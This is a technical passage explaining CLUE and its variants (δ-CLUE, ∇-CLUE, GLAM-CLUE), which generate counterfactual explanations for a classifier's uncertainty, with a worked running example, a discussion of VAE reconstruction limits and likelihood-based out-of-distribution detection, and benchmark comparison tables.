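The objective usually has several local minima, so the starting point affects which one the search finds. Starting from the encoder's output puts the first candidate close to the original. Antorán and colleagues also tried starting every search from a code of all zeros. On MNIST, starting from the encoder's output led to smaller changes for a similar reduction in uncertainty. On the credit data it helped slightly, and on the three data sets with fewer features it made no visible difference.

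They moved the code with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each step, at a learning rate of 0.1. Each search ran for at least three steps and at most 35, stopping early if the total fell by less than 1% of its starting value for three steps in a row. This rule doesn't test whether the model has become confident. In a few cases the search ended on an input hardly less uncertain than the original, which Antorán and colleagues attributed to a bad starting point. Anyone using CLUE should therefore compare the final entropy with the monitor's threshold and discard the counterfactual if the entropy is still too high.

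The reviewer sees the difference between the counterfactual and the original. Some of that difference is only the VAE's reconstruction gap. To hide this gap in tabular data, Antorán and colleagues highlighted a continuous feature only if it had moved by at least 15 percentile points of the training distribution. For images, they squared the change in each pixel and kept its sign, which makes small changes fainter relative to large ones.

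### The search in the running example

Suppose that a VAE has learned the training data of the running example, in which feature 2 is always 0. One number is enough for the code. The encoder keeps feature 1 and ignores feature 2, and the decoder turns a code z into the input (z, 0). With λ_x = 0.2, λ_y = 0 and the absolute distance, the objective for the flagged input (0.5, 3) is

L(z) = H(z, 0) + 0.2 (|z − 0.5| + 3)

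The search starts at z = 0.5. The table follows it to the minimum and a little beyond.

| Code z | Decoded input | Entropy | Weighted distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | (0.5, 0) | 0.582 | 0.600 | 1.182 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.365 | 0.700 | 1.065 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0.191 | 0.800 | 0.991 |
| 1.75 (minimum) | (1.75, 0) | 0.132 | 0.850 | 0.982 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
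| 2.5 | (2.5, 0) | 0.040 | 1.000 | 1.040 |

At the start, each unit moved right in z lowers the entropy by 0.39 nats and increases the distance term by only 0.2. The drop in entropy shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The two rates are equal near z = 1.75, and beyond that point the distance term grows faster than the entropy falls. Between z = 1.5 and this minimum, the total falls by only 0.009, less than 1% of its starting value, so CLUE's stopping rule might end the search slightly short of 1.75.

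The counterfactual is therefore about (1.75, 0). Compared with (0.5, 3), its first feature is 1.25 higher and its second has dropped from 3 to 0. The model is less confident on it than on (3.33, 1.99), where the plain gradient step ended, but both features now have values that occur in the training data. The VAE changed the second feature before the search took its first step, because the decoder can only produce a 0 there. The entropy fell from 0.688 to 0.582 with that change.

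Other values of λ_x give very different explanations. With λ_x = 0.05, the search would end near z = 2.68, beyond the center of the right-hand class, with an entropy of 0.030. With λ_x = 0.5, the search would not move, because the entropy never falls by more than 0.45 nats per unit of z. The result would be (0.5, 0), whose entropy of 0.582 is still above the monitor's threshold of 0.5.

### Several explanations for one input

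The objective in the running example has a second local minimum at z = −1.75, in the left-hand class. The entropy there is also 0.132, but the distance is greater, so the total is 1.182. A search that starts at z = 0.5 can't reach this minimum, because the entropy peaks at 0.693 between them, at z = 0. The reviewer would see only the right-hand explanation, although the model originally gave that class a probability of only 55%.

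Antorán and colleagues suggested adding a little random noise to the starting code and running CLUE several times. They did this for a woman over 45 in COMPAS, a data set that records whether criminal defendants reoffended. One search removed her prior conviction and reduced the charge from a felony to a misdemeanor. Another made her male and younger. Both searches brought the uncertainty below the threshold, but a third, which changed her race and age, did not. A reviewer who saw only one of the two successful results could easily mistake it for the whole reason for the model's uncertainty.

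#### δ-CLUE

Small random noise leaves much of the latent space unexplored, and nothing stops a search from wandering far away. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, fix both problems by searching inside a ball of radius δ around the original code. They start many searches at different places in the ball. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the algorithm puts the code back on its surface:

z ← z₀ + δ (z − z₀) / ‖z − z₀‖

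(The formula printed in the paper omits the first z₀, so it would center the ball on the origin of the latent space.) At the end, the algorithm keeps only the counterfactuals whose entropy is below a threshold, so the resulting set can be empty.

In the running example, a radius of 2.5 allows codes from −2 to 3. Searches from different starting points find both z = 1.75 and z = −1.75, one explanation for each class. A radius of 1 allows only codes from −0.5 to 1.5. Searches that move right stop at 1.5, where the entropy of 0.191 is low enough to pass. The algorithm discards the results of searches that move left, because they stop at −0.5, where the entropy is still 0.582.

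Ley and colleagues tested this on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set, with 100 searches for each digit and radii from 0.5 to 3.5. Searches in larger balls found counterfactuals that were more confident but further from the original. With a small radius, nearly every search ended on the surface of the ball, and the results typically belonged to a single class. The results covered several classes when the radius was larger, so one badly written digit could become a clear 7 or a clear 9. Searches that started at random points found more classes than those that started between the original and the nearest confident training example of each class.

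The radius δ has to be chosen carefully, because without a limit the searches can reach a confident example of any class. The labels in the set therefore depend partly on δ, not only on the input. Counterfactuals in a set can also vary widely in quality. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) later used the same eight digits and found that the worst of each 100 counterfactuals had high entropy and were far from the original, so someone still has to choose which ones to show.

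Distance is a crude measure of similarity. A digit shifted sideways by five pixels looks almost the same to a person, but Ley and colleagues found that it is quite far from the original by simple distance measures, whether these compare the images or their codes. A search that minimizes such a distance can therefore miss the change that a person would find smallest.

#### ∇-CLUE

Many of the 100 results from δ-CLUE are near-duplicates. ∇-CLUE, which Ley and colleagues also introduced in 2021, searches for k counterfactuals together and rewards them for being different:

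L(z₁, …, zₖ) = (1/k) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) − λ_D D(z₁, …, zₖ)

Here D measures diversity and λ_D sets how much it counts. With λ_D = 0, this is δ-CLUE again. In their main experiments, D is the determinant of a k-by-k matrix whose entry for codes i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two codes a distance d apart, this simplifies to

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + d)²

Two identical codes score 0. The codes 1.75 and −1.75 from the running example are 3.5 apart and score 0.95. But 1.5 and 2 already score 0.56, even though the model assigns both to the right-hand class with high confidence and a reviewer would learn much the same thing from each. A high diversity score therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanations differ in a way that matters to people.

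With ten counterfactuals per input, raising λ_D increased diversity on almost every measure Ley and colleagues tried, including ones the search did not optimize, while average uncertainty rose only a little. They also tested finding counterfactuals one at a time and penalizing each new one for being close to the earlier ones. With 100 per input, this did worse than δ-CLUE and reduced diversity. Another sequential version uses D itself, but the printed formula adds the diversity term to a loss that the search minimizes. The term needs a minus sign in an implementation, because otherwise the search would favor duplicates.

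### GLAM-CLUE

Speed is the other weakness of CLUE. Every step of every search has to evaluate the classifier's uncertainty, and for a Bayesian network that means running many sampled networks. GLAM-CLUE (Global Amortised CLUE), from the same 2021 paper, replaces the search with a single shift θ that it learns for a whole group of inputs. To explain a new input, it encodes it, adds θ to the code and decodes the result:

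x′ = g(z₀ + θ)

To learn θ, Ley and colleagues divide the training examples of a class into uncertain and certain ones. They then choose the shift that brings the decoded uncertain examples as close as possible to their nearest certain examples, with a penalty on the size of θ to keep the changes small. The loss has no uncertainty term, and the classifier is used only to decide which examples are certain, so a user still has to check that the model is confident on each result.

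On a CPU, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per MNIST counterfactual and CLUE took 4.68 seconds. For all the uncertain 4s in the test set, GLAM-CLUE took about 1 second, plus 17.6 seconds to learn the shift, and CLUE took about 220 seconds. Much of GLAM-CLUE's speed comes from not searching. Replacing an uncertain digit with its nearest confident training example also took about 0.024 seconds, but tended to change the digit much more. GLAM-CLUE's counterfactuals were comparable to CLUE's in entropy and distance. The best shifts came from training on pairs of uncertain digits and their CLUE counterfactuals, which requires running CLUE many times beforehand.

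A single shift can work only if the uncertain inputs in a group all need roughly the same change. In the running example, a shift of +1.25 moves the code from 0.5 to 1.75, the same code the CLUE search reached. The same shift moves an uncertain input on the left from −0.6 to 0.65, but this barely changes the entropy, from 0.54 to 0.52, so the left-hand class needs its own shift. Even within a class, the uncertain examples may lie on several sides of the certain ones, and then no single shift suits them all. Ley and colleagues suggest splitting such a class into clusters or replacing the shift with a more flexible mapping.

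Separate shifts also require knowing the class of an uncertain input, which the model often can't determine. When Ley and colleagues applied the shift for 4s to uncertain 4s, the classifier classified 98% of the results as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE, but they already knew that the inputs were 4s. When the class is unknown, they suggest trying the shifts for several classes and keeping the best result. An unfamiliar input may belong to none of the classes, and the experiments didn't include such inputs.

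### Which version to use

For a single flagged input, δ-CLUE with a moderate number of starts is usually the best choice. A single CLUE search is about as simple and takes a fraction of the time, but it returns only one counterfactual when there are often several. Seeing several matters most when the input may be unfamiliar. If a reviewer sees a strange object turned into a confident 7, they may conclude that it was a badly written 7. Seeing it turned into a 7, a 9 and a 2 makes that mistake less likely, but doesn't prove that the input is unfamiliar, since an ambiguous digit can give a similar set.

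∇-CLUE makes sense when a reviewer has time for only a few explanations, because δ-CLUE would need many more searches to cover the same variety. However, ∇-CLUE adds another weight to tune, and the determinant becomes slow to compute for large sets.

GLAM-CLUE suits an audit of thousands of familiar inputs with known classes, for example to find out what generally makes the model unsure about 4s. The shift summarizes the whole group and can be decoded and inspected. GLAM-CLUE is a poor fit for individual alarms from a monitor, because the shift comes from familiar inputs that may have little in common with the flagged one. Its speed also matters little there, since a person will look at the result anyway and a few seconds per input is rarely a problem.

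### Newer methods with a different aim

Most recent work that combines counterfactuals and uncertainty explains a *prediction*. The user names a preferred label, such as "loan approved", and the method finds the smallest change to the input that leads to it. The method avoids regions where the model's uncertainty is high, because a counterfactual there may be unreliable. CLUE explains the uncertainty itself and has no preferred label. In the running example, the model leans toward the right-hand class for (0.5, 3). A confident counterfactual for the prediction would therefore lie on the left, near (−1.75, 0), while CLUE finds (1.75, 0) on the right.

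Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, offer the clearest guarantee. They use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It does this by checking on held-out calibration examples how badly the classifier's scores can fit the true label, and keeping every label that fits no worse than a cut-off. CONFEX looks for the nearest input x′ whose label set C(x′) contains only the desired label y⁺:

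minimize dist(x₀, x′) subject to C(x′) = {y⁺}

The usual guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover counterfactuals, which are found by a search. With a single cut-off for all inputs, the search could end up far from any data, in a region where the classifier happened to be confident. The main version of CONFEX therefore divides the input space into small regions and computes a cut-off for each from the calibration examples inside it. If a candidate is too far from those examples, the cut-off is infinite, so every label stays in the set and the candidate can't qualify.

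This protects against unfamiliar counterfactuals, which low entropy alone does not do. On California house-price data, the regional cut-offs raised a density-based plausibility score from 0.36 to 0.72 for a neural network, but the counterfactuals were about seven times as far from the original (0.21 against 0.03). These figures are for the region size that gave the best plausibility, so a user who doesn't compare sizes may get worse results. The solver finds the nearest valid counterfactual, but it scales poorly to very large models.

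To explain uncertainty, one could run CONFEX once for each label, including the one the model already favors, and keep the closest result. This would come close to CLUE's aim, with a stronger check on where the counterfactual lies. Bilkhoo and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be practical only for small models with few labels.

Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, address a different failure. Retraining a model can shift its decision boundary, so a counterfactual that worked before may stop working. They train a generator to produce counterfactuals that get the desired label on average across many plausible models. On a data set of spam emails, its counterfactuals got the desired label from all five newly trained networks, while three earlier methods averaged between 53% and 77%. Each counterfactual took about 0.001 seconds, which isn't comparable with GLAM-CLUE's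 0.024 seconds because that figure comes from images and a different computer. Like GLAM-CLUE, the generator does the slow computation in advance, but its training uses the models' predictions directly.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require a counterfactual to have both high confidence and low variance across a Bayesian model's predictions, and derive probabilistic guarantees for when the model changes. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) steers the search toward a target label while keeping aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty low. Both methods would reject a candidate like (0.5, 3), on which the sampled models disagree, but if they relied on the predicted probabilities alone, they might not reject (4, 3), the unfamiliar input on which the models agree.

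Uncertainty can also help predict which counterfactuals will be stable. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) found on ten data sets that inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty tended to have more consistent counterfactuals. This is probably because ambiguous inputs are close to the boundary between two classes, so a small change can cross it and the explanation has less room to vary.

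Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives the usual counterfactual search a probabilistic reading. Suppose that a search minimizes η ℓ(x′) + d(x₀, x′), where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and η is a weight. The result is then the most probable point of a distribution over possible counterfactuals:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−η ℓ(x′) − d(x₀, x′))

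Kinjo's method aims at a desired output, but the same algebra works if H replaces ℓ. CLUE's result then becomes the peak of a similar distribution over codes, and δ-CLUE's set becomes a rough map of its peaks. Sampling from the whole distribution would show how much the explanations vary, but averaging them would be unsafe. In Kinjo's two-dimensional simulation, the average counterfactual fell short of the region with the desired output, and its squared error was 3.65, compared with 0.43 for the estimated peak. Averaging also fails in the running example, where the two explanations have codes 1.75 and −1.75. Their average is 0, where the model is as uncertain as it can be.

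## What the generative model keeps and what it erases

CLUE takes every candidate counterfactual from the decoder of a VAE to try to keep it on the data manifold. In practice, this ensures only that the VAE can produce the candidate. The difference hardly matters for a familiar input that the VAE rebuilds well, but an unfamiliar input may have a feature that the decoder can't produce. The VAE loses that feature when it rebuilds the input, before the search for lower uncertainty begins.

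CLUE may not find the closest in-distribution match for an unfamiliar input, although Antorán and colleagues write that it returns the "nearest in-distribution analog." The encoder was trained only on familiar inputs, so nothing guarantees that it maps an unfamiliar one to the best available code. The distance term in the search can correct a bad starting code, but only by moving to another output that the decoder can produce.

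### Two changes in one explanation

In the running example, the VAE rebuilds (0.5, 3) as (0.5, 0), and the search then moves to (1.75, 0). The table splits the entropy at each stage into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

| Stage | Input | H | Hₐ | Hₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 3) | 0.688 | 0.228 | 0.460 |
| Rebuilt | (0.5, 0) | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | (1.75, 0) | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0 |

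Rebuilding the input removes all 0.460 nats of epistemic uncertainty, because the two sampled models disagree only about feature 2. Total entropy falls by only 0.106 nats because aleatoric uncertainty rises at the same time. The search then removes another 0.450 nats, all of it ambiguity between the two classes. Someone who looked only at total entropy would credit the search with four fifths of the reduction, even though the search did nothing about what made the input unfamiliar.

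The change from the original to the counterfactual can be split in the same way. If z₀ is the encoder's code and z′ is the code where the search ends, then

x′ − x₀ = (g(z₀) − x₀) + (g(z′) − g(z₀))

The length of g(z₀) − x₀ is the reconstruction gap, and the length of g(z′) − g(z₀) is the latent move. For (0.5, 3), rebuilding changes the input by (0, −3) and the search changes it by (1.25, 0). In absolute distance, that is a gap of 3 and a latent move of 1.25, for a total of 4.25. (With real data the two lengths can add up to more than the total, because the search may undo part of what rebuilding changed.)

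An auditor can see from the latent move which change, among those the VAE can express, makes the classifier confident. Here the input was too close to the boundary between the classes. A familiar input at (0.5, 0) would have the same latent move and counterfactual, so an auditor who saw only the counterfactual couldn't tell the two inputs apart.

The reconstruction gap of 3 does tell them apart. It shows that the VAE can't reproduce part of the input, but not whether that part affects the classifier's uncertainty. If neither sampled model had used feature 2, the VAE would still have set it to 0, and the explanation would have highlighted a feature with no effect on the uncertainty. To check this, the auditor has to run the classifier on the rebuilt input. Here the epistemic uncertainty drops to 0, so feature 2 did affect it.

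The gap doesn't depend on the monitor either. It is also 3 for (4, 3), the unfamiliar input that the monitor accepts, so the gap is worth recording for every input, not just the flagged ones.

### How much the VAE should be able to rebuild

A large gap can also mean that the VAE reconstructs inputs poorly. In 2020, Antorán and colleagues generated CLUEs with VAEs of different capacities. On MNIST, low-capacity VAEs significantly reduced the classifier's entropy on uncertain digits just by reconstructing them, probably because they smoothed away the odd strokes that had made the classifier unsure. The classifier was more certain about the counterfactuals than about the originals, but the counterfactuals contained unnecessary changes. The explanations highlighted details that the VAE couldn't reproduce, whether or not those details contributed to the classifier's uncertainty.

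As the generative model's capacity increased, the rebuilt digits kept more of the original uncertainty, which left more uncertainty for the search to explain. The counterfactuals also moved closer to the originals, while their entropy stayed about the same. Data sets with more features needed larger latent spaces. The main experiments used 4 dimensions for the criminal-justice data, 8 for the credit data and 20 for the digits.

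Antorán and colleagues point out that unlabeled data can help train a powerful VAE when labeled data are scarce. This is good advice for explanations, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires some care, because unlabeled data collected in deployment may already contain such inputs. A VAE trained on them could learn to reconstruct them.

More capacity has a drawback even with clean data. If the VAE in the running example had a code of two numbers and copied both features, it would rebuild (0.5, 3) perfectly. The gap would be 0, and the reconstruction would keep all of the epistemic uncertainty. But the decoder would no longer keep feature 2 near 0. With λ_x = 0.2, the search wouldn't leave its starting point, because the entropy changes by at most 0.025 nats per unit of either feature, while each unit of distance adds a penalty of 0.2. A smaller λ_x would let the search move, but it could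 end at a low-entropy input with feature 2 well above 0. The VAE has to be flexible enough to keep the unusual details of familiar inputs and limited enough to exclude unrealistic inputs, and no capacity setting guarantees both.

### Codes that decode to nonsense

Training a VAE also pulls its codes toward a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), which is usually a standard bell curve in each dimension. The codes that the training data actually use have their own distribution, the average of what the encoder produces for the N training examples:

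q(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(z | xᵢ)

*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) calls the mismatch between the prior p(z) and the aggregate posterior q(z) the hole problem. In some regions, p(z) is high but q(z) is low. The decoder was trained on few codes from these regions, so its output there can be unrealistic.

Antorán and colleagues visualized the holes by training a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST. Digits of the same class formed clusters, and codes between the clusters or at the outer edges decoded to poor digits. Their Bayesian network was uncertain about these poor digits.

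That uncertainty gives CLUE some protection, because the search moves away from inputs on which the classifier is unsure. The distance term also helps. However, CLUE's objective contains neither p(z) nor q(z), so no term directly keeps the search out of a hole. If the classifier is confident about what a hole decodes to, as it is about (4, 3), the search can end there.

The VAE's own likelihood might not reveal the problem. In *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018), Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed chose latent codes that were likely under the prior but rare among the codes of the training data, and decoded them. These codes were scattered throughout the latent space, so a search could not avoid them by staying out of one region. The decoded images looked bad, but for CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity portraits), the VAE gave them a higher likelihood than real images.

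Closing the holes can make the VAE rebuild its inputs less accurately. VAE training balances the quality of the rebuilt inputs against how closely the codes match the prior, and *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) describes the weight on the prior as controlling this trade-off. A high weight almost eliminates the holes, while a low weight leaves larger holes but preserves more detail, which CLUE needs. One remedy is to train a second VAE on the codes of the first. Antorán and colleagues did this for the model that supplied their artificial test data, and codes drawn from the second VAE's prior produced clean digits. Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, avoid the mismatch between codes and prior by design.

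### A small gap proves little

The reconstruction gap identifies (0.5, 3) as unfamiliar because the decoder can't produce a second feature of 3. The input (10, 0) is just as far from anything in the training data, but the VAE copies its first feature and reconstructs the input perfectly. Its gap is 0 and its entropy is nearly 0, so neither measure would flag it as unfamiliar.

Real autoencoders have the same weakness. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that they can rebuild anomalies far outside the range of the training data, which can then go completely undetected. Anomalies can also be missed where two familiar classes meet in the latent space. Reconstruction error should rise as the training data become sparser, but *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that ordinary training only makes the error small on the training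 data and puts no lower limit on it elsewhere. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore warns against reading the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

Replacing the VAE with a diffusion model doesn't solve this. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares detectors on 12 pairs of image data sets. One detector adds noise to an image and measures how well a diffusion model restores it. Its average AUROC is 0.817, but with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it scores 0.496 on celebrity portraits and 0.462 on CIFAR-10, both slightly worse than guessing.

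A simplified version of their theoretical example shows how an unfamiliar input can have a smaller error than familiar ones. Suppose that familiar data take only the values −2 and 2, and that an unfamiliar input has the value 0. Heavy noise removes most of the information about the starting value, so the model reconstructs every input as roughly the average of the familiar values, 0. The error is then about 2 for familiar inputs and almost 0 for the unfamiliar one. With light noise, the model restores −2 and 2 nearly perfectly but moves the unfamiliar input to one of them, so the unfamiliar input has the larger error.

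Javid and colleagues therefore combine the restoration error with a measure of how strongly the diffusion model's internal features react to small changes in the input. The combination raises the average AUROC to 0.897 and takes 0.28 seconds per image. The AUROC for celebrity portraits against CIFAR-100 is still only 0.544.

### Why likelihood is not a safe substitute

If neither the classifier's uncertainty nor the reconstruction gap is reliable, the generative model's likelihood seems a natural alternative. It estimates p_in(x), how common an input is among familiar ones, so it should be low for an unfamiliar input.

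In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that gives exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. With 3,072 values per image, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. VAEs and a third type of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

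The problem persists in newer models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model, a recent relative of diffusion models, on CIFAR-10. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 against images of house numbers, which means the model gave the house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about nine out of ten pairs. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, the likelihood of a diffusion model had an average AUROC of 0.584. The flow-matching model gave the highest likelihoods to simple images with constant backgrounds. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recordings of brain activity, where segments with completely flat channels got high likelihoods. A model could therefore rate the recording from a disconnected sensor as especially normal.

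#### High density and typical inputs

One explanation for the reversal is that likelihood measures density at a point, while familiar inputs may lie mostly away from the points of highest density. For example, if you draw 3,072 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the most likely single outcome is all zeros, but a real draw is almost always about 55 units away from it (the square root of 3,072). Researchers disagree about how much of the reversal this explains, and some blame errors in the trained models instead.

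Bomatter and colleagues use the same fact to build a better test. Their model can turn an image back into noise, and for a familiar image the noise values should look like independent draws from a bell curve. They check the shape of the distribution and look for patterns among the values. When the unfamiliar images are house numbers, this raises the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.946. When they are celebrity portraits, it reaches only 0.671, and the test also flags some familiar images with large plain backgrounds.

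Li and colleagues object that the result of any typicality test depends on which property it checks. A point of all zeros is extremely unusual in its distance from the center but ordinary in the average of its values.

#### Even a perfect likelihood is not enough

Their more basic objection is that, by Bayes' rule, whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), and the likelihood gives only the denominator. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. In that case p_out(x) is constant and does not affect the ranking, but house numbers are not spread uniformly over all possible images.

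Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve of the same width centered on 2. A model that matches the familiar data exactly has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's center far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then ranks inputs from left to right. When they fitted bell curves to an image classifier's features, making the fit worse also steadily improved detection.

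Likelihood can still be useful for tabular data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested normalizing flows on 47 tabular data sets. They found that the reversal was rare and that likelihood was competitive with 13 other methods. They attribute the difference from images to the number of features and the correlations between them. Likelihood is therefore a reasonable second score for monitoring credit applications. Anyone using it on images should first test it on simple, unfamiliar ones.

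### Doing without a generative model

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, avoid the decoder's limits by searching the input space directly. They replace the generative model with an ensemble of classifiers, on the theory that the classifiers will disagree about unrealistic inputs. Their method explains a prediction, so the user first chooses a target class y′. The search then minimizes the average loss

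(1/M) Σₘ −ln pₘ(y′ | x′)

This also lowers the uncertainty, because the loss can reach 0 only if every classifier gives the target class a probability of 1. At each step, the algorithm finds the feature with the largest effect on the loss and changes it by a fixed amount. It stops when it reaches the step limit or the ensemble is confident enough.

A plain search of this kind could easily produce adversarial examples. Each classifier is therefore trained partly on adversarial examples, which makes this less likely by discouraging the classifier from relying on noise.

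The realism score is the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class, divided by the error of one trained on the original class. Lower scores are better. On MNIST, the ensemble method scored 0.98, compared with 1.12 for an earlier method that uses autoencoders in its search. On breast-cancer data, the scores were 0.89 and 2.81. The ensemble method changed inputs less than the earlier method did on MNIST, but about twice as much on the two tabular data sets. Adding classifiers to the ensemble improved realism up to about ten classifiers, after which the gains leveled off. The ensemble method searches without a generative model, but the evidence for its realism still depends on autoencoders.

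In the running example, the approach leaves the unfamiliar feature in place. Suppose the target is the right-hand class, each step is 0.5 and the search stops at 97% confidence. Starting from (0.5, 3), feature 1 has about twice the effect of feature 2 at every step, so the search changes only feature 1 and ends at (3, 3). The entropy there is 0.112 nats, but feature 2 is still 3. Adversarial training might make this worse. Feature 2 carries no information about the label in the training data, so the training would push its weight toward 0 in both models and shrink the disagreement between them that showed the input was unfamiliar.

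Real ensembles have more varied members, and Schut and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial training improves uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. Their method is a sensible choice when a good generative model is hard to train and an ensemble is already available. However, the digits it generates have rougher strokes than real ones, and it has no equivalent of the reconstruction gap. A VAE is more useful for auditing unfamiliar inputs, as long as the auditor also looks at the reconstructed input.

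### Checks to run before trusting a generator

1. Rebuild familiar inputs that the VAE didn't train on, especially uncertain ones, and run the classifier on the results. If the entropy drops sharply before any search, the VAE is erasing what the explanation is supposed to show. Compare the epistemic part separately, because the total can hide the change.
2. Record the usual reconstruction gap for familiar inputs. A gap of 3 means something only if familiar inputs have much smaller ones.
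3. For inputs with a large gap, run the search with only the distance term. If the gap shrinks a lot, the encoder chose a poor code. Otherwise, the decoder probably can't produce the missing feature.
4. Rebuild inputs that are known to be unfamiliar, including blank images, flat signals and values far outside the training range. Then search for inputs that are far from the training data but have a small gap, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* recommends.
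5. Decode codes from the prior and from the paths of several searches, and look at the results. Check whether the final codes are close to any that the training data use.
6. Train a second VAE from a different random start and repeat some of the explanations. If the highlighted features change, they reflect the generator more than the classifier.
7. Show reviewers the original, the rebuilt input and the counterfactual side by side, so that they can see what had disappeared before the search began.

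## Checking that the explanation is true and useful

A counterfactual with low entropy shows only that the model is confident about it. In the running example, the plain gradient step from (0.5, 3) ended near (3.33, 1.99), where the model is very confident without good reason. To find out whether a change removes a real source of uncertainty or exploits a flaw in the model, a tester has to know how uncertain the label really is, and real data sets don't include that information.

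### A data source with known uncertainty

Antorán and colleagues got around this in 2020 by building the data source themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on a real data set so that it learns inputs and labels together. From here on, treat this model as the true source of the data.
2. Draw artificial examples from the source. Use them to train the Bayesian network and the VAE that CLUE searches.
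3. Draw new examples, pick those on which the network is uncertain, and generate a counterfactual for each.
4. Compute the source's label probabilities for each original and its counterfactual, and compare them.

If a counterfactual exploits a quirk of the network, the source probably doesn't share that quirk, so the label should be as uncertain as before.

A good counterfactual should be informative, meaning that it changes the features that really cause the uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, the measure is the average drop in the entropy of the source's label probabilities:

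ΔH = average of H_source(x₀) − H_source(x′)

Epistemic uncertainty depends on the network, so the source has no value for it. Antorán and colleagues use the drop in the network's error instead, counting the source's most likely label as the right answer:

Δerr = average of err(x₀) − err(x′)

A good counterfactual should also be relevant, meaning realistic and close to the original. One version of the test measures relevance as the sum of the absolute changes in all features. Another penalizes a counterfactual that is less likely than the original under the source's density.

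In the running example, suppose the source always sets feature 2 to 0 and gives the right-hand class a probability of σ(2x₁). For the familiar input (0.5, 0), CLUE's counterfactual is (1.75, 0). The true entropy falls from 0.582 to 0.132 nats, so the explanation is informative. The error, measured as cross-entropy, also falls, from 0.313 to 0.030. But the sampled models all give the same prediction for (0.5, 0), so there was no epistemic uncertainty to remove. Error can fall just because the counterfactual is less ambiguous, so Δerr is a rough proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

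### Where CLUE wins and loses

The comparison included local sensitivity, the plain gradient step, and U-FIDO, which keeps some features of the input and replaces the rest with a generative model's expected values. The five data sets cover law students' grades (LSAT), reoffending (COMPAS), red wine quality, credit-card defaults and handwritten digits.

Each method has a setting that trades informativeness against relevance. Antorán and colleagues tried a range of settings and scored the best compromise from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). An explanation that changes nothing is perfectly relevant but completely uninformative, so it scores 0.71. The table gives the scores for both versions of relevance.

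| Data set (features) | Uncertainty | Sensitivity, distance | CLUE, distance | U-FIDO, distance | Sensitivity, density | CLUE, density | U-FIDO, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4) | epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0 |
| LSAT (4) | aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0 |
| COMPAS (7) | epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS (7) | aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
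| Wine (11) | epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Wine (11) | aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Credit (23) | epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Credit (23) | aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| MNIST (784) | epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| MNIST (784) | aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

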